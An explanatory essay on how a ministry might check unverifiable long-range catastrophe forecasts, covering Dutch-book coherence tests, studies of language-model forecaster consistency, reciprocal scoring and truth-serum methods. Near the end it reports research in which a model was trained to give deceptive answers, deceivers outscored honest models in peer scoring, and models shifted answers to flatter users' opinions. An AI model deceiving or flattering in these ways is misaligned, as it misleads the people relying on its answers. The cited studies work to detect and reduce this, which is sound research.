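Suppose an adviser puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic this century at 4%. She also says that it is 3% if the ministry runs the monitoring programme and 3.5% if it does not. Let $C$ be the catastrophe and $M$ the ministry running the programme. The rules of probability require that

$$P(C)=P(M)\,P(C\mid M)+\left[1-P(M)\right]P(C\mid \text{not }M).$$

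The overall figure is a weighted average of the other two, so it must lie between 3% and 3.5%, however likely the ministry is to run the programme. If the ministry has a 60% chance of running it, the overall figure must be 3.2%.

A bettor could make a certain profit from this mistake if the adviser were willing to trade at her own figures. The bettor sells her a $4 ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, and buys two tickets from her. One costs $3 and pays $100 if the catastrophe happens and the programme runs, with a refund if it doesn't run. The other costs $3.50 and pays $100 if the catastrophe happens and the programme doesn't run, with a refund if it does.

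| | Programme runs | Programme does not run |
|---|---|---|
| Bettor receives | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Bettor pays, after the refund | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| Profit if the catastrophe does not happen | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Profit if it happens (she collects $100 and owes $100) | $1.00 | $0.50 |

The bettor makes at least 50 cents whatever happens, so nobody has to wait until 2100 to see that the adviser has made a mistake. But the bets don't show how to correct it. She could make her figures consistent by lowering the overall figure to 3.2%, which leaves the programme's benefit at 0.5 percentage points. She could also do it by keeping the 4%, raising the figure without the programme to 5%, and putting the chance of the programme running at 50%, which makes the benefit 2 points.

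Before objecting, a reviewer should ask what the adviser means by "with the programme". The rule applies if she means the chance of catastrophe given that the ministry turns out to run the programme. If she means the effect of starting it immediately, as in the questions Karger and colleagues recommended, the overall figure can fall outside the range, but only if the programme would make things worse in some circumstances. She could defend all three figures if she believed that ministers tend to fund monitoring where it backfires and neglect it where it would help, but that belief would need a lot of justification.

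### One per cent a year

Changing the time period can reveal another kind of mistake. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% in every year that civilisation has survived so far, the chance over a century is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 63.4\%.$$

An adviser who puts the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe at 1% a year and 4% a century has contradicted herself if she thinks the risk is constant. A constant risk of 1% a year comes to about 63% over a century. The total is less than 100% because a catastrophe can only happen in a year that civilisation has reached. A constant risk that comes to 4% over a century is about 0.04% a year.

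She might reply that the risk is high now and will soon fall. For the total to be only 4%, a risk that starts at 1% has to fall by about a quarter every year. That claim is much more specific than her original one, and reviewers can ask what would make the risk fall so fast.

Mistaking the period a risk figure covers can also change how valuable a programme looks. Cutting the century's risk from 1.0% to 0.9% is a benefit of 0.1 percentage points. If the same two figures are yearly risks, the programme lowers the century's risk from 63.4% to 59.5%, a benefit of 3.9 points. A reader who confused the two would misjudge the benefit by a factor of nearly 40.

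### De Finetti's theorem

The bettor's certain profit illustrates a general result that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. As Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality*, a finite set of stated probabilities obeys the rules of probability if and only if it allows no Dutch book, which is a combination of bets that makes a profit in every possible outcome.

The "if" part means that when a reviewer has searched every combination of bets on the adviser's figures and found none that guarantees a profit, at least one full set of probabilities fits all the figures. No further test of the same figures can then find a contradiction.

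A computer can do this search quickly. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the largest guaranteed profit as a measure of incoherence:

$$\ell(p)=\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, and $b_i$ is the bettor's stake on it, which is negative if she bets against it. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses her stakes to make her worst result as good as possible. Her stakes can total at most 1, since without this limit she could double her profit by doubling every bet.

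The measure also has a meaning that does not involve money. It is the smallest limit we could put on the change to each probability and still be able to make the whole set coherent. If $\ell$ is 0.05, at least one probability must change by 5 percentage points or more to make the set coherent.

In one worked example, a model predicted a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in units of its usual daily variation. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. At these probabilities, a bettor can buy a bet on each narrow range that pays one third if it wins, for 0.2611 in total, and sell a bet on the wide range with the same payout for 0.2722. If the return lands in the wide range, one of the bets she bought pays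 exactly what she owes on the one she sold. If it lands outside, none of the bets pays out. She keeps the difference of 0.0111 either way.

### Fifteen models and a cup of coffee

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 language models questions like these about 100 pairs of a stock and a date in late 2025. They asked each of the 14 questions about a stock in a separate conversation, much as unconnected users would.

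Coherence scores, measured as average guaranteed profit, ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The models ranked similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical order. Coherence scores differed clearly in 101 of the 105 pairs of models, and Brier scores in only 32. Some models may have been trained on text from after the test dates, which could have affected their accuracy scores.

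Andrews and Sarkar then added irrelevant remarks to the questions they gave GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models. Incoherence rose when the user mentioned that they had drunk coffee that morning or that a phone battery was at 70%. It rose most, about tenfold, when the user said they felt optimistic about the stock or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. 95% of the model's answers were the same in all five attempts, so chance variation was not the main cause of its incoherence.

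When the researchers asked all 14 questions together, incoherence almost disappeared. That is encouraging for anyone who wants coherent figures, but it also means that an adviser who puts all her memo's figures in one table will probably notice if they don't add up, and can easily adjust them. The ministry would learn more by asking for related figures on separate occasions, or by putting the questions to separate copies of an AI system.

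The same test works for distant dates. Andrews and Sarkar asked about a stock's return on a single day two, five and ten years ahead, and found average profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. These are about four times the average profit for the next trading day, although the questions were also longer and more complicated. Nobody can yet know how accurate the answers were.

### Which contradictions go with bad forecasts?

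In an earlier study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) compared ten kinds of consistency check. They tested forecasters built from eight language models on questions from prediction platforms and questions written from news articles, all of which had answers by late August 2024. The table shows the correlation between each type of inconsistency, measured by guaranteed profit, and worse Brier scores. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

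| Check | Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Chance of A, times chance of B given A, equals chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Opposites | Chances of A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | The same question gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| With and without | The overall figure is the right average of the other two | 0.20 | −0.11 |
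| All ten checks together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 correlation is impressive, but it is the highest of many from a small group of forecasters, so part of it is probably luck. The conditional check still did well on the news questions, which suggests the link is real.

The check that the adviser's 4%, 3% and 3.5% failed was a poor guide to forecasting accuracy. With a different way of measuring violations, its correlation rose to 0.77 on the platform questions but was still only 0.06 on the news questions. The adviser has certainly made a mistake, but the ministry can't conclude from these results that forecasters who often make this mistake are worse than others.

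One reason for the difference may be that a forecaster can easily pass some checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that one who answers 50% to every question passes the opposites, rewording, and with-and-without checks. She fails the conditional check because 50% of 50% is 25%, not the 50% she answered.

Better models may also just be better at both tasks. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten checks together. The other way of measuring violations gave higher correlations for the ten checks, 0.85 and 0.66.

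Coherence also seems to correlate with accuracy in people. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) cites evidence for this and introduces a questionnaire that tests how well people apply the rules of probability. An organisation could use such a questionnaire to help choose forecasters before any of their forecasts can be checked.

### Repairing the figures

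If inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, it is tempting to correct their figures. Some improvement is guaranteed. Let $p$ be the stated probabilities for a set of related events, $\hat p$ the nearest coherent set, and $y$ what happens, with 1 for each event that occurs and 0 for each that does not. Then

$$\sum_i(\hat p_i-y_i)^2\;\le\;\sum_i(p_i-y_i)^2-\sum_i(p_i-\hat p_i)^2.$$

The total squared error falls by at least the squared distance that the figures moved, whatever happens. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes experiments by Osherson and Vardi in which removing the contradictions in people's forecasts improved their Brier scores.

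But the guaranteed gain can be tiny. In the stock example, the repair moves each of the three figures by 0.0111 and reduces the total squared error by only 0.0004. The guarantee also covers only the total for the whole set, so an individual forecast can get worse. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, imagine a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent pair is 45% for both. If the right figures were 40% and 30%, the repair would have changed the first forecast from correct to incorrect.

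Paleka and colleagues tried a similar repair on a language model's forecasts. For each question, they generated related questions, worked out which consistent set of forecasts a bettor would use against the model's answers, and took the new forecast for the original question from that set. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

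Yuan and colleagues had more success by giving a model the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the figures. They took questions from a public forecasting benchmark and had one model write related questions for each, such as its opposite. GPT-5.1, with access to web search, then forecast every question separately. They then trained a smaller model to read all the related forecasts and their reasoning, and to revise the figures. The training rewarded accuracy on questions with known answers, penalised inconsistency, and discouraged large changes.

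On 1,587 new questions, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the various kinds of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%. The table compares these results with those of other methods and of versions that leave out one ingredient. Negative figures are improvements on the original forecasts.

| Method | Brier score | Failure to add up to 100% | Probabilities in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
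| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Nearest consistent figures | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 asked to make the figures consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

GPT-5.1 removed every contradiction from the forecasts but made them less accurate. It was given the questions, the original figures and the rules, and it could choose any consistent set of figures. Its choice could therefore be further from the truth than the consistent set nearest the original figures.

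The second row matters most for the ministry because it shows that forecasts were just as accurate without any penalty for inconsistency, so the penalty didn't cause the gain in accuracy. The gain didn't require related questions either. The Brier score still improved by 8.9% when Yuan and colleagues instead gave the model ten separate attempts at the same question. Most of the gain seems to have come from learning how to weigh reasoning using questions with known answers, and the ministry has no known answers for 2100.

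Training a model on outcomes without targeting consistency can make some of its forecasts more consistent and others less. Chandak and colleagues ran Paleka's checks on their forecasting model before and after training it on news questions, using questions about events up to 2028. Their detailed results show that inconsistency fell overall by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, although the main text of the paper gives 44% and 19%. Forecasts that two events would both happen became much more consistent with the forecasts for each event. But forecasts for an event and its opposite became less consistent, by 46% on one measure and 37% on the other. So if the ministry's adviser is a model trained on outcomes, the ministry should still check that the model's chances of collapse and survival add up to 100%.

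### Coherent and wrong

A dogmatist can pass all of these tests. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. She will lose nearly every bet, but no bettor can make a guaranteed profit from her, because her figures don't contradict one another.

Consistency alone doesn't limit how large a benefit an adviser can claim. The adviser could consistently be certain that civilisation will collapse without the programme and survive with it, or certain that it will survive either way. Each memo's figures were also consistent, although the three memos were equally careful and their estimates of the programme's benefit differed by up to a factor of a hundred.

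Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, works out how much we can learn about a forecaster's calibration from her answers when nobody knows the outcomes. Sometimes the answers prove that her calibration is off by at least a certain amount. If they prove nothing, her calibration is only "not refuted", because an error in a coherent set of beliefs can't be detected from the answers alone.

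Kato also shows that a contradiction can make a forecaster look worse than she is. Suppose she always knows whether an event will happen and correctly answers 0% or 100%, but always answers 50% when asked whether it won't happen. If the event happens half the time, she is perfectly calibrated on both questions, yet her two answers always add up to 50% or 150% instead of 100%. The size of a contradiction is therefore a poor guide to how far an adviser's figures are from the truth.

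The correlations between coherence and accuracy also come from questions whose answers were soon known, such as the next day's stock returns or events within a few months. Applying them to the next century is an assumption, even if careless mistakes spoil forecasts at any range. A model with more relevant information can give more accurate answers about next month. If nobody knows the facts that will decide what happens in 2100, the most careful forecasters may give more consistent forecasts without being any more accurate.

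Researchers could test the assumption over longer periods than they have so far. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 sets of related questions about events up to 2028, so anyone who stores models' answers now can later compare the answers' coherence with their accuracy. Old forecasts may help too. Participants in the 25-year study of nuclear proliferation gave chances for 5, 10 and 25 years, so a researcher could check whether participants who ever gave a lower chance for a longer period were less accurate.

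### Changing the question

Some useful tests need no arithmetic, and the simplest is to reword a question and see whether the answer changes. Fluri and colleagues did this with 104 forecasting questions, and for 12.5% of them GPT-4's answers to different wordings were more than 20 percentage points apart. Repeating a question in the same words produced far fewer such gaps, so random variation doesn't explain most of them. Rewording is therefore good at finding unstable answers, but consistency across wordings was only weakly linked to accuracy on Paleka's news questions.

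A group can pass this test even on a question about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its survey of AI researchers explains that the organisers randomly gave people one of three differently worded questions about AI causing human extinction or a similar disaster. In 2023, the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. This is reassuring, given that asking for odds in the survey of the public lowered estimates about a millionfold. However, similar medians don't show that each researcher would have answered all three versions consistently, and a group can give the same wrong answer to every version.

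A similar test is to show an AI adviser the same evidence twice in different orders, once with the laboratory accidents first and once with the flu outbreaks first. If the order carries no information, a coherent forecaster should reach the same probability both times. Andrews and Sarkar shuffled their questions when asking them together, but they did not measure how much the order mattered. The test is easy to run and logically sound, but these studies provide no evidence that forecasters who pass it are more accurate.

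Changing the horizon has a better record of finding mistakes. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record or the number of people who have climbed Everest, for five different years between 2025 and 2040. Its answers seriously broke this rule on 16% of the questions. A ministry could ask for the risk by 2050, 2075 and 2100 in separate conversations, then check that the figures never fall and that they match the yearly risks. However, Fluri and colleagues could not measure whether models that passed the test were more accurate.

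Reviewers can also make one feature of a case better or worse and see whether the verdict changes in the wrong direction. When Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 criminal suspects, they found 78 cases in which it refused bail but granted it after they made the suspect's record worse. Similarly, an adviser who recommends the monitoring programme at $20 million should not reject it at $10 million.

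Andrews describes a more systematic test of choices. Suppose an AI system divides a budget between sequencing and vaccines several times, at different prices. It picks plan A when it could have afforded plan B, then picks B when A would have been cheaper. No fixed ranking of the plans can explain both choices. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat shows that if a set of choices contains no such contradiction, either directly between two plans or through a chain of others, some consistent set of preferences fits all the choices. Andrews emphasises that those preferences could still be terrible.

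A system can make consistent choices and still give inconsistent forecasts. Andrews cites a study in which GPT-3.5 chose more consistently than people in simple budget tasks with two goods. But in Fluri's tests, GPT-3.5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in over half of the pairs. So a system that spends the ministry's money sensibly may still give contradictory figures for the risk.

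The ministry could also ask the adviser to argue the opposite case and then give the probability again. Fluri and colleagues tested a similar method by having GPT-4 write the opposite of each question and answer both together. The share of opposite pairs with serious contradictions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but answers to reworded questions became slightly less consistent. The researchers did not test whether the forecasts became more accurate.

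A change of mind after such an exercise is not a mistake in itself, because writing out the other side may bring up something the adviser had overlooked. The problem is a change that someone could have predicted. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures this by comparing a model's beliefs before and after it has reasoned further or seen new evidence. If $b_0$ is the earlier probability and $b_1$ the later one, a coherent forecaster's changes should satisfy

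$$E[\,b_1-b_0\mid b_0\,]=0.$$

The adviser will often change her mind, but it should not be possible to predict the direction from her earlier estimate. If a model that starts above 50% usually moves higher and one that starts below usually moves lower, further reasoning is mostly reinforcing what the model already believed. The same rule applies when the adviser writes the case against a programme. If doing so lowers her estimate of the programme's benefit by a fifth on average, her estimates for new programmes are too high by her own standards, and she should lower them even before writing the opposing case.

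## Can forecasters be scored against one another?

Besides testing an adviser's figures for consistency with each other, the ministry could compare them with other people's figures and pay her for coming close. In the version that Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scoring, organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two teams that cannot communicate, and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Each forecaster's prize depends on the squared distance between their prediction and the other team's actual median. The organisers can therefore pay the prizes as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about 2100.

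Paying forecasters early matters when the question is about a catastrophe. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) gives the example of an expert who estimates the chance that a firm will go bankrupt, when the firm will pay her only after the quarter ends. She maximises her expected payment by saying zero, because she will collect nothing if the firm fails. Someone forecasting the collapse of civilisation has the same incentive if she is paid only after the outcome is known, but not if she is paid next week.

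### Why a lazy answer could win

A forecaster who only has to match other people's answers may not do any work. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They all win a large prize if their answers match and nothing if they don't.

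An equilibrium is a set of answers where nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. This game has three, because everyone can settle on 0, on 100 million or on 500 million. If Anna and Charlie are going to say 0, Bob would lose the prize by doing the modelling.

Now suppose Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that at least one person will. They can't win with 0 or 100 million any more, because one answer will certainly be 500 million. If the prize is worth the effort, both of them will do the modelling too. They don't need to know who that person is, and the argument still works with a million forecasters.

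However, it relies on the all-or-nothing prize. In the real scheme, forecasters have to match a median, and one diligent person in a team of twelve doesn't change it. If the other eleven answer 0, the median is still 0, so the best prediction of it is also 0. Organisers therefore need most members of at least one team to be diligent.

Bob and Charlie must also expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer. This is fairly reasonable for next month's oil price. But one careful modeller might estimate 50 million deaths from a century of pandemics, and another 5 billion. Bob would then have a better chance of matching Anna by looking up the best-known published estimate than by building his own model.

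### A test on questions with answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions whose answers they could check within a month, such as the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new Covid-19 cases in India on 30 June. They randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter.

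The table gives each group's median error on a scale where the lottery group's average is 0 and lower is better. (The lottery group's median is below 0 because a few very bad forecasters raised its average.)

| Prize for | People | Error of best estimates | Error of full ranges | Median time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Closeness to the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
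| Closeness to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters (closeness to the outcome) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

People who tried to match the superforecasters did as well on best estimates as people who tried to match the outcome, but slightly worse on full ranges, which also included how high or low the figure might go. Both groups clearly beat the lottery group.

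This is good evidence that the prize made people try harder, but the study was not a full test of the method. As Lehmann points out, participants were predicting the forecasts of experts whom they had reason to think were more accurate than themselves, rather than those of a group like their own. They were also told in the instructions that being as accurate as possible was the best way to win. The superforecasters were competing for a prize based on real outcomes, which gave them a reason to be accurate that a panel on the year 2100 would lack.

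### Asking about an effect

The ministry wants to know what its programme would change, so the wording of the question matters as much as the prize. Forecasts of the risk with and without the programme, like the forecasts of deaths with and without a mask mandate, can be badly misleading about the programme's effect even if they are accurate, because governments tend to act when the danger is high.

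Suppose the century is equally likely to be a dangerous one, with a 1.8% risk of collapse, or a safer one, with a 0.2% risk. The programme removes a tenth of the risk in either case. Ministers have some idea which kind of century they are in, so they fund the programme in 80% of the dangerous centuries and 20% of the safer ones. (All these figures are made up.)

| Question | Risk with the programme | Risk without it | Apparent effect |
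|---|---|---|---|
| What is the risk if the ministry turns out to fund it, or not? | 1.33% | 0.52% | Raises the risk by 0.81 points |
| What is the risk if the ministry starts it now, or never does? | 0.90% | 1.00% | Lowers the risk by 0.10 points |

In the first row, most centuries with the programme are dangerous, so a helpful programme seems to more than double the risk. In the second row, forecasters assume the decision without inferring from it how dangerous the century is, so both figures cover the same mixture of centuries.

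Forecasts have to assume that the programme starts immediately, because forecasters who imagine it starting in ten years also have to guess what those ten years will be like. The estimated benefit also depends on what the policy is compared with. Karger and colleagues mostly compare a policy with the world as it is, in which the government might adopt the policy anyway. In this example the overall risk is 0.93%, so the programme's estimated benefit would be only 0.03 percentage points. Karger and colleagues suggest also asking for a forecast that rules the policy out.

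### Thirteen Covid-19 policies

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues put this kind of question to two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters. Over two weeks, the teams estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 in 2020, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted any one of 11 policies or either of two combinations of them. The table ranks the policies by the median forecast of deaths prevented that year.

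| Policy | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| Mask mandate, stay-at-home order and free masks together | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 |
| Closed schools, vaccine prize and contact tracing together | 20,000 |
| Free masks for everyone | 16,500 |
| Closed schools | 15,000 |
| $100 billion for testing | 13,500 |
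| Closed indoor dining | 10,250 |
| Closed universities | 10,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 |

The two teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The ranking also looks sensible. For example, the forecasters expected the first combination to save fewer lives than its three parts would save separately, presumably because masks achieve less when people are at home.

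Later research partly supports the ranking. Sharma and coworkers, who studied 114 areas of Europe, also found that limits on large gatherings did little and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. Other analyses found only weak evidence for contact tracing. But several also found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that the version in their study was stricter than most American orders. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues against being too impressed by agreement with published research, since the forecasters may simply have found the best-known paper and repeated its results.

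The forecasts of total deaths are more revealing, because people could check them. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, with a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By the end of September, the country had already reported almost 317,000. Other projections at the time were similar, so reciprocal scoring did not cause these errors, but forecasters lost no prize money for errors they shared with the other team.

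### Errors that both teams share

Let $\theta$ be the true answer, $b$ an error that everyone shares, and $\varepsilon_i$ forecaster $i$'s own error. Her forecast is then $f_i=\theta+b+\varepsilon_i$. The other team's median is $m=\theta+b+\varepsilon_m$, where $\varepsilon_m$ is whatever remains of that team's individual errors. Her prize depends on

$$(f_i-m)^2=(\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_m)^2.$$

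Both $\theta$ and $b$ have dropped out. If everyone overestimates the effect of early detection tenfold, they earn the same prizes as they would with no shared error. To prove that forecasters should report their best estimates, Karger and colleagues assume that each person's information is unbiased, so $b$ is zero.

The method also penalises forecasters for reporting what the other team doesn't know. Suppose a virologist has seen an unpublished experiment and now thinks the programme would cut the risk by 0.3 percentage points, while everyone else thinks 0.1. She gives a 10% chance that the other team's median will reflect the experiment. To maximise her expected prize, she should report 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.12 percentage points, which is only a tenth of the way from everyone else's estimate to her own.

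Of the 19 forecasters in the Covid-19 tournament who completed an anonymous survey, seven said they had sometimes shifted their answers away from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average. Three of the 19 thought they had information the other team lacked, and four suspected the other team of bias.

Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%. This is a good answer for facts in an obscure newspaper article, but less convincing for an unpublished experiment. If each person had a 0.1% chance of finding that, the whole team would miss it 95% of the time. Even at 10% each, only about five people would find the fact, and they would have to persuade about 21 others before most of the team agreed. In the 2022 tournament on existential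 risk, four months of argument barely changed anyone's mind. Large teams also can't help with facts that nobody has, such as how often a severe outbreak would end civilisation.

Their other main reply is to choose forecasters with proven records, who have less reason to suspect one another of bias. This works when the record covers similar questions. For questions about 2100, the choice of forecasters could decide the answer. Two teams drawn from the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament would probably settle on a chance of human extinction by 2100 near 1%, and two teams of its experts on one near 6%. Each pair would agree, and the ministry could not tell which pair was closer to the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute still lists how short-run accuracy relates to accuracy over five to eight years as an open question.

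The method is more useful as a supplement to scoring on outcomes. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that scoring people on how well they predict other people's forecasts identifies skill almost as well as scoring them on outcomes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose attaching a reciprocal question to every question that is slow to resolve, so that forecasters get some feedback within days. They call such scores a silver standard and advise trusting them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict something observable.

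### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, is an older method that puts less pressure on people to join the majority. It asks each person for her own answer and for the share of people who will give each possible answer. She earns more if her answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. In the form that Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use, her score is

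$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\sum_j \bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}.$$

Here $k$ is her answer, $\bar x_k$ is the share of people who gave it, and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share. The second term penalizes bad predictions. It is zero if her own predictions $y_j$ match the actual shares, and negative otherwise.

Suppose the ministry asks 100 virologists whether the programme would make the century safer, and 30 say yes.

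| | Those who say yes | Those who say no |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 30 | 70 |
| Their prediction of how many will say yes | 40% | 20% |
| Score for the answer | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Total | 0.18 | −0.08 |

"Yes" scores well because 30% of people gave that answer, while the average prediction was about 25%. Answering honestly raises a person's expected score because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is yes therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts on average. Prelec's result requires a large group of people who start with the same beliefs and expect everyone else to answer honestly.

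The virologists who said yes score higher even though they are a minority, but this doesn't show that they are right. Every score would stay the same if all 100 people reversed both their answers and their predictions.

There is also little evidence about how well these methods work in practice. Lehmann found that most experiments on the truth serum told people that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the scoring. This made answers more accurate, but the same statement might have done so without the truth serum. Gao and coworkers tested peer prediction, a family of methods that reward an answer for how well it predicts other people's answers. Players could see what each combination of reports would pay, and they soon learned to coordinate on false reports. People who received a flat fee were more truthful. In a more encouraging experiment on unlikely events, Atanasov and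 coworkers found that paying people for closeness to a combined forecast improved their accuracy about as much as paying them by Brier score. Lehmann concludes that nobody should rely on these mechanisms for policy yet.

### Language models that predict one another

Peer prediction may suit language models better than people, because developers can run it thousands of times without explaining it to anyone. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) have several models answer a question and a separate, often much smaller model score them. The scoring model estimates how likely one participant's answer is, then estimates it again after reading a second participant's answer. If the estimate rises from 10% to 40%, the second participant receives a score of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The idea is that an honest, informative answer should make other answers easier to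 predict.

The researchers first trained a model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores, without using any correct answers, and this restored most of the lost accuracy. The scoring model had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model being trained, yet it produced better results than an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters.

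But the method's success varied by subject. The correlation between peer scores and true accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In one test with four participants, the deceivers outscored the honest models once they made up half the group. With a smaller scoring model, the method worked against two deceivers but gave mixed results against three.

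Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward to stop a small model from changing its answers to match users' opinions. They treated 64 answers from the model as if they came from separate respondents. Before training, the model changed its answer on 23% of true-or-false questions when a user stated an opinion. Training reduced this to 4% and raised the model's accuracy in these cases from 80% to 93%. The model could already answer most of the questions correctly, so it only had to learn to keep its answers. The reward is based on the model's own answers, so it can't add knowledge about 2100 that the model lacks.

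Models may also agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave five open models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet agreement between some pairs of models reached 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. On real questions, the models were better at predicting each other's answers, which reciprocal scoring would reward, than at identifying the truth.

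Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also combined 125 answers to each question in five ways, including a "surprise rule" that picks the answer that is more common than the models predicted. No rule reliably beat a single answer. On forecasting questions, none did better than chance, although models trained on news outcomes might have done better. On a small set of very hard questions, choosing the opposite of the surprise rule's answer was right 80% of the time.

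Other results on voting are mixed. *Consensus Is All You Need* (2025) reports that a majority vote of four strong models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When those models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between models can be a good check on reasoning, but treats the independence of their errors as the deciding factor.

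Researchers had the correct answers on Colombian law, so they could measure how often the models shared an error. The ministry has no such answers for 2100. If it used two teams made up of copies of the same model, they would predict each other's answers almost perfectly and earn nearly the full prize, however wrong they were. Mixed teams of people and models would help, but nobody could measure how many shared errors remained.

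### Scoring today's forecasters against later ones

A reader's suggestion in *Mantic Monday 11/15* would let later evidence affect the score, which can't happen when two teams answer in the same week. Organisers would pay today's forecasters for predicting what forecasters will say in five years. Those forecasters would earn money for predicting the next group's forecasts, and so on until the last group predicts the outcome itself. For example, if drills in 2029 showed that officials ignore early warnings, forecasters in 2031 would probably think less of the monitoring programme, and anyone who had overrated it in 2026 would lose money.

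The chain corrects only the errors that new evidence exposes, and forecasters in 2031 will know little more than we do about how often a severe outbreak would end civilisation. The post's example is a forecast of whether the American economy will be larger than China's in 2100, which would eventually be checked against a published figure. The ministry's chain would end with forecasters who know how the century went with the programme but still have to guess how it would have gone without it.

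## How much weight should an unchecked claim carry?

Whichever method the ministry uses, nobody can compare its estimate with the result, so it has to decide how far to act on an unchecked estimate. Suppose the monitoring programme costs $20 million a year, or $1.5 billion by 2100. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate that saving a life with insecticide-treated bednets costs about $4,000, so $1.5 billion spent on nets would save about 375,000 people. If a collapse would kill 8 billion people, cutting its chance by the adviser's estimate of 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives on average, without counting anyone born later. The programme therefore saves more lives on average than the nets if the adviser's estimate deserves at least about 5% of its face value.

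### Multiplying by a very large future

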